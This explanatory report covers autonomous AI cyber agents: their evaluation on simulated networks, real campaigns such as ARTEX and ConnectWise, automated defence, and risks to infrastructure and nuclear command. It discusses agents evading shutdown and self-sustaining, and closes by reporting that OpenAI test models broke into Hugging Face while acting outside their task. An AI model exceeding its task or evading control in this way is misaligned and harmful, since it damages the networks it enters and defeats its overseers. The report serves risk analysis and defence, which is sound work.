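# Cyberwarfare between autonomous AI agents, and how it could damage infrastructure and reach nuclear command

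## Cyber agents, control systems and nuclear command: what the reader needs to know

In cyberwarfare, states or groups working for them attack computer networks to spy on an adversary, disrupt its services or damage its equipment. Until recently, people did nearly all of the skilled work. AI systems now carry out many of the steps themselves, for both attackers and defenders, and the two sides' systems can meet on one network with few people watching. Most of these encounters would end as most hacking does, in stolen files or temporary disruption at one company. Researchers are concerned about the rarer conflict that breaks equipment, spreads from one public service to another and alarms a government with nuclear weapons.

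### Cyber agents and how much they do alone

A cyber agent is an AI system that uses software tools to plan and carry out steps of a network attack or defence on its own. Attacking agents break into networks, while defending agents detect and contain intrusions and repair the damage.

Security testers and criminals have long used automated programs that scan for known weaknesses or carry out a prewritten attack. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) classes these programs as passive instruments, whose output follows mostly from fixed signatures and scripts. An agent that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, doesn't need such a script. According to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), it can pick out the part of a website that looks weak, write a program to test that part, read the result and adjust, much as a human hacker would.

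That paper borrows the car industry's levels of driving automation and sets out six for security work, from no tools at all to a system that handles every task in all conditions. For following a conflict, three degrees are enough:

- Assistance: the AI suggests options or drafts code, and a human hacker decides and acts. (Strictly, a system that only does this is an adviser and not yet a cyber agent.)
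- Supervised operation: the AI runs most of the steps, while people choose the target and approve the moves that matter. In one 2025 campaign, according to the online journal Just Security, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated 80 to 90 percent of the work in this way.
- Independent operation: a person sets at most a goal, and the AI runs the whole operation.

*CAI Fluency* (2025) makes almost the same distinctions. In June 2025, *Cybersecurity AI* still described full independence as an aspiration, but the field has advanced a lot since then.

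*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's autonomy, or how far it acts without its user, from its skill, or how well it performs on tests, and adds that most published measures of autonomy rely on tests of skill anyway. The difference matters for risk because an agent that takes over a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attack and defence) without help shows that it can work alone, not that any military would let it. So far, attackers seem more willing than defenders to let agents act alone. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 attacking systems with 35 defending ones and placed 39 of the attackers, but few of the defenders, at a level where systems largely run without human approval. One likely reason is that when an attacker's agent makes a mistake, it affects someone else's network.

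### Two names for the independent agent

Dubber and Lazar (June 2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, define military AI cyber agents as fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations. They argue that researchers had focused on the wrong threats. People who worried about losing control of AI wrote vaguely about superintelligence, and military ethicists concentrated on armed robots, which, unlike software, run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim cyber agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services can coerce an enemy, and because a small state could keep an agent as a "dead hand" that retaliates after an enemy has cut off the state's leaders.

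Dubber and Lazar argue from motive and feasibility, and knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They showed that AI tools already existed for every stage of an attack except the last, where the attacker decides what to do with the access and when. A sceptic can object that such agents will be brittle, failing on inputs that their makers didn't foresee or that an enemy planted. Dubber and Lazar reply that software can read a network more easily than a battlefield because network traffic follows well-specified rules, but they concede that brittleness remains a problem.

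*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (Kraprayoon, Ee and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines such an agent as one that can start and sustain an entire attack campaign without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or above. The level comes from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from an amateur with $1,000 and several days to a leading state that puts up to 1,000 people and $1 billion into a single operation. The agent must reach at least the middle step, which is equivalent to about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million. It must also be able to keep itself running by acquiring computers and other resources, coordinating its copies and evading shutdown. A system that depends on its operator's servers would not qualify, however skilled it is at breaking in.

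Dubber and Lazar's term refers to a military purpose, while Kraprayoon and colleagues' term refers to a level of ability, which a criminal gang's agent could also reach. The 2026 report treats the agent as a weapon and also, if its operators lose control, as a hostile actor. It identifies two "tail risks" (unlikely but very grave outcomes): a lasting loss of control, and a cyber operation that sets off unintended nuclear escalation. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought such agents were possible by the end of the decade, based on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can finish. That growth has since sped up, so the agents may arrive sooner.

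### An attack on an invented power company

Security specialists divide an attack into stages. The "Cyber Kill Chain" from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin has seven, and MITRE's *ATT&CK Matrix for Enterprise*, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, has fourteen. Six are enough here. The target in this example is Harrow Valley Electric, an invented company that supplies half a million homes.

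The attacker first finds out who works at the company and which of its computers face the internet. It then gets in, either through a convincing message that a billing clerk opens or through a flaw in the company's remote-access software. If the flaw is a zero-day, meaning it is unknown to those who could fix it, no update exists to close it. The clerk's account gives access to very little, so the attacker looks for a way to gain an administrator's privileges. With those, it can move through the network from billing towards the engineers' machines and the computers that run the substations. It also leaves hidden ways back in that still work after a password is changed or a machine is restarted. Finally, it copies files, wipes servers or opens circuit breakers.

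Real attackers often return to earlier stages, and some go no further than maintaining their access. For now, a state may want only the ability to black out Harrow Valley during a future crisis. As Kraprayoon and colleagues note, planning, scouting and preparing the means of entry take up most of a campaign's time and labour, and an agent would shorten this work.

The company's defenders have matching tasks. They try to prevent intrusions by closing known flaws, restricting accounts and separating the billing systems from the substations. They try to detect the intrusions they can't prevent, for example by noticing when the clerk's account starts requesting engineering files at three in the morning. They contain an intrusion by locking the account and disconnecting machines, repair the systems by removing the hidden ways back in, and recover by restoring data and service from backups. The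 Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) groups this work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

An attacker has to get through every stage its attack depends on, so defenders may need to catch it at only one. But they have to contain it faster than it can move, which is the argument for using AI agents in defense. Attribution, working out who carried out an attack, usually takes longer. Harrow Valley can restore power without knowing who attacked it, but a government that wants to retaliate has to know.

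### Office networks and control systems

Harrow Valley has two kinds of network. Its office network handles data such as bills, mail and payroll. Its control system is made up of the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the basic unit of a control system as a loop. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, and an actuator (a valve, switch or motor) makes the correction. Each cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes.

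The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly switches machinery. One at a Harrow Valley substation might read a transformer's temperature and start the cooling fans when it rises above a set limit. Engineers write the PLC's instructions and load them from a workstation, which makes that workstation a valuable target for an intruder.

The two kinds of network call for different care, as NIST's comparison shows:

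| | Office network | Control system |
|---|---|---|
| Chief concern | Confidential and correct data | Human safety, then the process |
| Delay | Often tolerable | Often unacceptable |
| Restarting a machine | A normal remedy | May be unacceptable |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | After thorough testing, in outages planned days or weeks ahead |
| Life of equipment | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

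Known flaws therefore go unfixed for longer in control systems, and some of the software is so old that its maker no longer issues updates. Disconnecting a suspicious computer, a routine defence in an office, can be dangerous in a plant, and NIST says any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable.

Control systems were once separate from other networks and ran on specialised hardware. Companies have since linked them to office networks with ordinary internet technology, for remote access and business data, so an attacker may well be able to get from an office computer to a circuit breaker. Doing so is still hard, because control networks use many proprietary protocols, and causing a particular physical effect requires understanding the machinery as well as the computers. Dubber and Lazar's reply about easily read networks is therefore weaker where software controls physical equipment.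 Many hazardous plants also have a safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate from the control system, though some newer designs let the two exchange data.

Even a successful attack on machinery may do limited harm. Damage is structural if it affects several sectors and outlasts the attack, through broken equipment, lost data or lost services. A regional blackout that ends the same evening is not structural damage, and neither is the loss of one turbine whose output other plants can replace.

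### Nuclear command: warning, decision, orders

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and systems that warn of attack, support the decision on how to respond and carry the orders. The American system, used as the example here, has more than 250 components, which accumulated over decades without a single overall design, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). Two of its five official functions, planning and the upkeep of forces, go on in the background. A cyber conflict could disrupt the other three within minutes: warning, decision support and the delivery of orders.

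Warning of a missile attack comes from satellites that detect the heat of a launch and from ground radars that then track the missile. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* calls for two independent sources of warning that work on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not be mistaken for an attack. Commanders then judge whether the warning is valid.

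The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons and confers with senior advisers over an emergency link. An intercontinental missile can arrive in less than thirty minutes, and detecting and assessing the attack takes up part of that time. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) points out that leaders in other crises might have days or weeks.

Orders go out as coded messages to missile silos, bombers and submarines. If an attack destroys the fixed command centres, aircraft can take over.

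The whole system has to meet what Cortino and Murphy describe as an "always/never" requirement. A president's order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands are in tension, because every lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also malfunction and block an authorised one.

Nuclear deterrence depends on having a force that can survive a first strike. If an enemy could destroy all of a country's weapons in one surprise attack, it might be tempted to try, and the country, knowing this, would feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. A force that can survive the attack and retaliate makes both much less likely. This is why nuclear states put weapons on submarines, which are hard to find. But a surviving submarine is no deterrent if the order to retaliate cannot reach it, so interference with communications can look like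 preparation for a first strike. Shanahan adds that a state which loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike pre-emptively.

### From an intrusion to a catastrophe

Six links connect a break-in at a company like Harrow Valley with the worst outcomes.

1. Attack: agents gain access to networks that matter, and keep it.
2. Automated defence: defending agents respond faster than people can check, and may do harm of their own by shutting down something vital.
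3. Spread: the attack travels beyond its target. It may do so as a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help, or through a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under common control.
4. Physical damage: the attack gets from computers to machinery and breaks it.
5. Cascade: one failure causes further failures in parts that depend on the first, as when a blackout stops the pumps at a waterworks. A common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or a flaw, can have a similar reach without any such dependence.
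6. Nuclear command: the conflict touches NC3, or leaders believe that it has. One route is entanglement, the use of the same networks, sensors or satellites for both nuclear and conventional missions.

Nuclear use at the end of this chain could be deliberate, with a leader choosing it as strategy. It could be inadvertent, resulting from misread or unforeseen effects of other fighting, which is the danger Kraprayoon and colleagues have in mind. It could also be accidental, with nobody having decided on it.

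The worst outcomes need several links to hold at once, which is the main reason to think them unlikely. If each of the six links had a 50% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be 1 in 64. The 50% is illustrative, since nobody has measured the real odds. The calculation may also understate the risk because the links share causes. For example, a jump in attacking agents' skill would make break-ins, spread and physical damage all more likely at once. Some paths also don't need all six links. Leaders who found an intruder in a missile-warning network during a crisis could panic before any attack had disrupted the power grid.

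## What attacking agents can do, in tests and in real campaigns

The evidence on attacking agents comes from tests and real intrusions. In a test, researchers know everything about the target and can repeat the attack, but the target is artificial. Investigators of real intrusions often struggle to tell how much of the work the AI did and how much its operators did. Both kinds of evidence became much stronger during 2026.

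### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from scouting to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete all 32 steps. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

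This network was an easy target. AISI had built a chain of weaknesses into it and let the model start from inside. There was no defensive software and nobody on guard, and the model lost nothing by setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and that it was impossible to say how the model would do against well-defended ones. A later version of Mythos finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

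The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that Mythos was clearly better at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. Attackers don't always need to find flaws themselves, because some are already published, and a software maker's fix shows where the flaw was. Google's threat analysts, quoted in Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026), say that attackers already use language models to work backwards from a fix to an attack on servers whose owners haven't installed it.

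AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. Three separate directories control the accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive work, computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and protective software watches for malicious activity. AISI did not deliberately build a route through these defences. It gave the agent a single objective, to gain administrative control of the research systems, but no passwords or hints about how to do it.

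In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that these two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. An unrelated fault cut short one further GPT-6 Astra run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The lowest level of RAND's scale is an amateur with $1,000 to spend, which would cover five GPT-6.2 Astra runs at $168 each.

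The models did original research as they worked. According to Help Net Security, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on any earlier range.

Zero Energy was still easier than a real company with the same defences would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work.
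- The protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to what it detected.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it worked badly inside the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
- A setup error in a router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers.

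Because of the router error, the test shows little about how well the models can break in. That may matter less than it seems, since attackers of all kinds already break in regularly. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts.

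The absence of defenders is a bigger gap. An alert security team might need less than an hour to stop a model that takes 15 hours and makes a lot of noise. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were neither evidence that a model could evade a capable team nor proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

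The safeguards protect the public only while a company keeps control of its model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind frontier models on cyber tasks. The gap is now 4 to 6 months, and Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

Separate tests by the security company Irregular address Epoch AI's doubt about finding flaws. Irregular asked models to discover zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" class.

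Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level for cyber risk. One way to reach that level is to devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this, apart from the head start.

### Agents in real campaigns

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Humans supervised the campaign, but AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic judged the attackers to be Chinese state-sponsored. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* calls this the first publicly documented state-backed campaign to use an advanced model as a core operator.

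That percentage covers only tactical work, and people still chose the targets. An operator who does a tenth of the work may still make every decision that could start or stop a crisis.

Within a year, anyone could download software that let them work in much the same way. In July 2026 a developer known as Autumn-27 posted ARTEX, a framework for authorised security testing, on the code-sharing site GitHub. A user types a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX divides the work among specialised agents and turns it into commands. It connects to outside AI models and has none of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning issued on 13 November, says that various attackers had used it since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies, hospitals and others.

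Some of these intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* describes as the fastest case, not an average. Kraprayoon and colleagues give an average of about eleven hours for intruders to get from first access to an attempt on the directory that controls a network's accounts. The two figures measure slightly different intervals, but both are too short for a defence that counts on having most of a day to respond.

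According to the FBI, ARTEX needs little human input beyond the initial goal, and attackers with minimal expertise can use it for complex operations. This is what the framework allows, and not every intrusion necessarily ran that way. Somebody still had to install the software, connect a model and pick the victims.

The attackers did not need the best models either. The most common models on the ARTEX systems that investigators examined were cheap ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which raised no visible objections when a user described the job as security testing.

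ARTEX also has weaknesses. It produces a lot of suspicious traffic, and in some intrusions ordinary security software blocked its attempts to reach the central servers. In South Korea, where attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people, the financial institutions lacked basic protections such as a second login step. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

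The best-known ARTEX case is the October 2026 compromise of ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their customers' computers. Breaking into such a supplier can give an attacker a way into many organisations at once. The FBI said in a November warning that the compromise had enabled access to more than 2,250 "tenants", meaning customers' separate areas in a cloud service. Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* quotes a later statement in which the bureau referred to "attempted authentication" against that number. The safer reading is that the attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 customers' systems, though it is unclear how many they entered.

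Microsoft concluded that an AI agent drove the ConnectWise attack. The security firm Huntress, which had its own data from the attack, broadly agrees, but its *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes an operator steering scripted tools. That sounds more supervised than independent, although people often cite the attack as autonomous.

On 30 November the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ARTEX and similar frameworks, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It says the agency had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no total, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert says that the frameworks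 automate stages of an attack but does not otherwise describe the human role. It is good evidence that agents have reached infrastructure organisations, but it gives no evidence that they disrupted any service there.

Officials also suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX against systems at the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to a New York Times report summarised in Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. China denies involvement, and investigators have not established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive. In Britain, more AI-assisted attacks were reported to the NCSC in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of that increase, though probably not all, may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

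### Old techniques at greater speed and scale

CISA's most important finding is that the frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more paths at once, but do not change the techniques they use or the flaws they target. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC similarly judges that AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

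The finding fits the cases above. Attackers breached the Korean institutions through weaknesses that security specialists have complained about for decades, and CISA gives defenders the familiar advice to expose fewer systems, install updates, strengthen logins, and divide networks so that an intruder can't move freely.

CISA's description may not stay true for long. It covers the attacks of 2026, many of which probably ran on cheap models. Stronger models devised their own techniques on Zero Energy. If open-weight models catch up with Astra in 2027, attackers could have both the scale of ARTEX and some of that ability to devise techniques.

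Even without new techniques, the speed and scale of agents would matter a great deal in a conflict between states. Suppose a government has enough skilled hackers to prepare attacks on five foreign utilities. It will choose the biggest, probably leaving out Harrow Valley Electric, which serves half a million homes. If agents do most of the work, the same staff might supervise fifty operations, and Harrow Valley becomes worth attacking. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. Agents, he says, make it practical to closely examine an obscure organisation's forgotten web pages and home-made software.

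This matters for structural damage, which by definition crosses several sectors. An attacker who can maintain access to one power company can cause a blackout, but disrupting electricity, water and hospitals in the same week takes access to many organisations at once, which until now has required a very large staff.

Faster attacks are also harder for people to respond to. Roth notes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. A government facing dozens of intrusions in one night would have to make many such decisions with poor information. It would also have more trouble identifying the attackers, because criminals and state-aligned groups now use the same public framework, ARTEX, and finding traces of it on a network does little to show who used it.

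States may be slower than criminals to rely on these tools. The frameworks currently sacrifice stealth for speed, and a state that wants to stay hidden in a power company's network until a future crisis needs stealth most. Agents that are easily detected are better suited to the opening hours of a conflict than to the years of preparation before it. States also have to worry about retaliation, and making an attack cheaper doesn't reduce that risk. Even so, the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro.

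### When agents could run a whole campaign

None of these cases involved an agent running a campaign for months by itself. In March 2026, Kraprayoon and colleagues published an estimate that such agents would appear between 2028 and 2030, based on models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

One rough threshold for an agent that could run a sustained campaign is a task horizon of one month of human work, about 192 hours. The time needed to reach it is the horizon's doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings, log₂(192 ÷ the present horizon in hours).

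The estimate for software tasks starts from a December 2025 model with a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each is 34 months, or until the end of 2028. The estimate for cyber tasks starts from a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes, which AISI measured in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there takes 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each leads to spring 2030.

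Both doubling times now look too slow. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, and two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat even that trend, as AISI reports. METR, the research non-profit behind the software figures, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours. The same arithmetic with the newer rates gives earlier dates:

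| Starting point | Doubling time | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min, December 2025 | 7 months (original estimate) | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min, mid-2025 | 8 months (original estimate) | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, same start | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 |
| Software, 27 h, November 2026 | 3.6 months | Autumn 2027 |

Models have already improved faster than the original trends predicted. At seven months per doubling, the software horizon would have been about 20 hours in November 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, the cyber horizon would have been about five hours in April 2026, but the newer version of Mythos completed all six of AISI's longest tasks, of eight to twelve hours, every time. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had timed few people on them. Still, the results probably understate what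 the models can do, because AISI capped how much computing they could use.

A horizon at 50 percent reliability may overstate what an agent can do in an attack, since some steps allow only one try. An agent that fails while breaking into a well-guarded network may alert the defenders and ruin the whole operation. Kraprayoon and colleagues note that the December 2025 model's horizon was over six hours at 50 percent reliability but 55 minutes at 80 percent. If the 80 percent horizon keeps doubling every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's data, it will reach month-long tasks in summer 2028. But an attacker can retry many steps without risk, for example by practising against a copy of the target's software, and for those a cheap model that usually fails can be good enough.

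The one-month threshold is also a guess. If a real campaign needs the equivalent of six months' work, that adds 2.6 doublings. At METR's latest rate, those doublings would take about nine months, rather than the year and a half Kraprayoon and colleagues would have expected.

The tests don't measure some of the skills a campaign requires, such as staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies of an agent and adapting to an opponent who is trying to stop it. A fully autonomous campaign won't be possible until agents have all of these skills. Based on task length alone, such a campaign now looks more likely to become possible in 2027 or 2028 than in 2030, but an agent that could do a month's work might still be caught in the first few days.

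## Automated defence, and what happens when it meets an automated attack

To catch an attacking agent early, defenders continuously collect signals, judge whether those signals show an attack, respond, and check that the response worked. Companies automated signal collection long ago, and some now use AI agents to judge the signals. People still make most of the high-stakes decisions about how to respond.

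### The defending agent's loop

Suppose the billing clerk's account at Harrow Valley Electric starts requesting engineering files at three in the morning. Programs on the company's laptops and servers automatically record the logins and connections, and fixed rules raise an alert for anything odd. This produces far more alerts than people can read. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026), which summarises an industry report on 25 million alerts, gives an average of about 450,000 a year per organisation, or some 1,230 a day.

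At the security software company Elastic, investigating one alert manually took 30 minutes, so 1,230 alerts a day would occupy 77 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Most security teams therefore investigate only the alerts marked as severe, which leaves about one real threat a week unexamined at the average organisation.

Elastic has cut the 30 minutes to under three. Ordinary database queries close obvious false alarms, AI agents investigate what remains, and a final agent writes a verdict before an analyst opens the case. Elastic sells the software involved, so this is probably close to a best case.

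A model's accuracy in judging alerts depends heavily on the procedure it follows. In a Norwegian experiment described in Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026), four language models received an alert and a summary of the network logs, and none of them recognised any real attacks. When the same models could choose from a set of database queries, read the results and ask for more evidence where necessary, they identified 93 percent of the attacks on average. But GPT-5-mini, which caught every attack, also labelled every harmless case "uncertain", so a person would have had to review all of them. The experiment covered only one attack scenario, and all four models were small or old.

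The usual division of labour looks roughly like this, though it varies a lot between organisations:

| Step | Usually automated | Usually waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Collect signals | Recording activity, raising alerts | Deciding what to record |
| Judge | Closing known false alarms and, increasingly, investigating the rest | Serious or uncertain cases |
| Respond | Quarantining a file, isolating a laptop, locking an ordinary account | Taking a server offline, revoking credentials that services depend on, patching vital systems, restoring from backup |
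| Check | Confirming that a command ran | Establishing that the intruder has gone |

People keep the decisions in the right-hand column because a mistaken response can itself do harm. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warn that intruders can deliberately create ambiguous signals to make an automated defence overreact. In their design, an agent must gather evidence before it can take a disruptive step. One part of the system looks for threats, a more cautious part challenges its findings, and a person decides when the two disagree too much. On a dataset of attacks on internet-connected devices, the design raised false alarms on 1.8 percent of harmless events, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 percent for three earlier systems. Even at 1.8 percent, a thousand harmless events would produce 18 false alarms, which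 would be far too many if each one disconnected a substation.

An investigation of 25 million security alerts examined the memory of machines in 82,000 cases and found 2,600 active infections. In 51 percent of those, the security software had already marked the threat as "mitigated". An automated defence that relies on that label will close the case while the infection is still active.

### Two DARPA contests

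DARPA, the US military's research agency, staged the first large contest between fully automated hacking systems in August 2016. Seven machines took part in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, on an isolated network and without human help. Each machine received the same unfamiliar programs, all of which contained flaws. It had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and break into its rivals' copies. The score for each program in each round was a product:

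score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 100 and measured whether the program still did its job at a reasonable speed. Security was 2 if no rival had broken in and 1 if any had. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the machine had broken into.

The formula penalised patches that reduced a program's availability. A machine whose patch kept intruders out but halved availability scored 50 × 2 × 1 = 100. Leaving the program alone and letting a rival in would have earned the same score (100 × 1 × 1). Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize, then finished last in a hacking tournament against human teams.

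DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, tested only defence. The seven finalists' systems used language models alongside older methods to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, in 45 minutes on average. They also found 18 real flaws. The results are good evidence that machines can repair software quickly and cheaply, but no opponent was trying to break in while they worked.

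### Language models on both sides

Balassone and colleagues put language models on both sides in another paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, from October 2025. They ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each. Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team ran two agents on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one to attack and one to defend. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent started with nothing but its target's network address. The results, over 46 team entries, depend on what counts as a successful defence:

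| Outcome | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained initial access | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept the service fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both, and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers by the loosest standard. The two stricter standards showed no statistically significant difference, but with only 23 matches, a real difference could easily have been missed. The comparison is also a little unfair to defenders, because it compares an attacker's first step with a complete defence. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine, and 12 matches were draws. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports similarly weak play in 20-minute matches, with success rates of 20 to 40 percent and lower rates for defence.

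By April 2026 the models were much better. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an attacking agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 one hour to capture marked files on two simulated networks, against different arrangements of defending agents.

| Defence | Files captured, 6-machine network | Files captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
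| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 | 0 |

Guarding a single machine achieved little because the attacker went through another one. Guarding all 30 machines stopped the attacker completely, and the single Opus agent that controlled them all used $1.31 worth of computing.

However, the defending agents protected the larger network by blocking so much traffic that every server became unreachable. At a real company, this defence would have caused the outage that the attacker may have wanted. It would also have earned no points under the Cyber Grand Challenge's formula, because no server was available.

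Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two professional training ranges, where defenders received administrators' passwords and a 30-minute head start. On one range, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On the other, which simulated a technology company, it took 45 percent fewer machines and progressed at a third of its former speed.

Alias Robotics, where several of the paper's authors work, developed a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, for organisations that can't send security data to an outside provider. On the simulated technology company, it detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus did, but then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out of the network. The attacker still took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence at all.

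### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 automated attackers broke into the real network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that AI agents carried out from start to finish, and that the company detected and analysed largely with its own AI. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents ran on OpenAI models that were under test and had acted outside their task.

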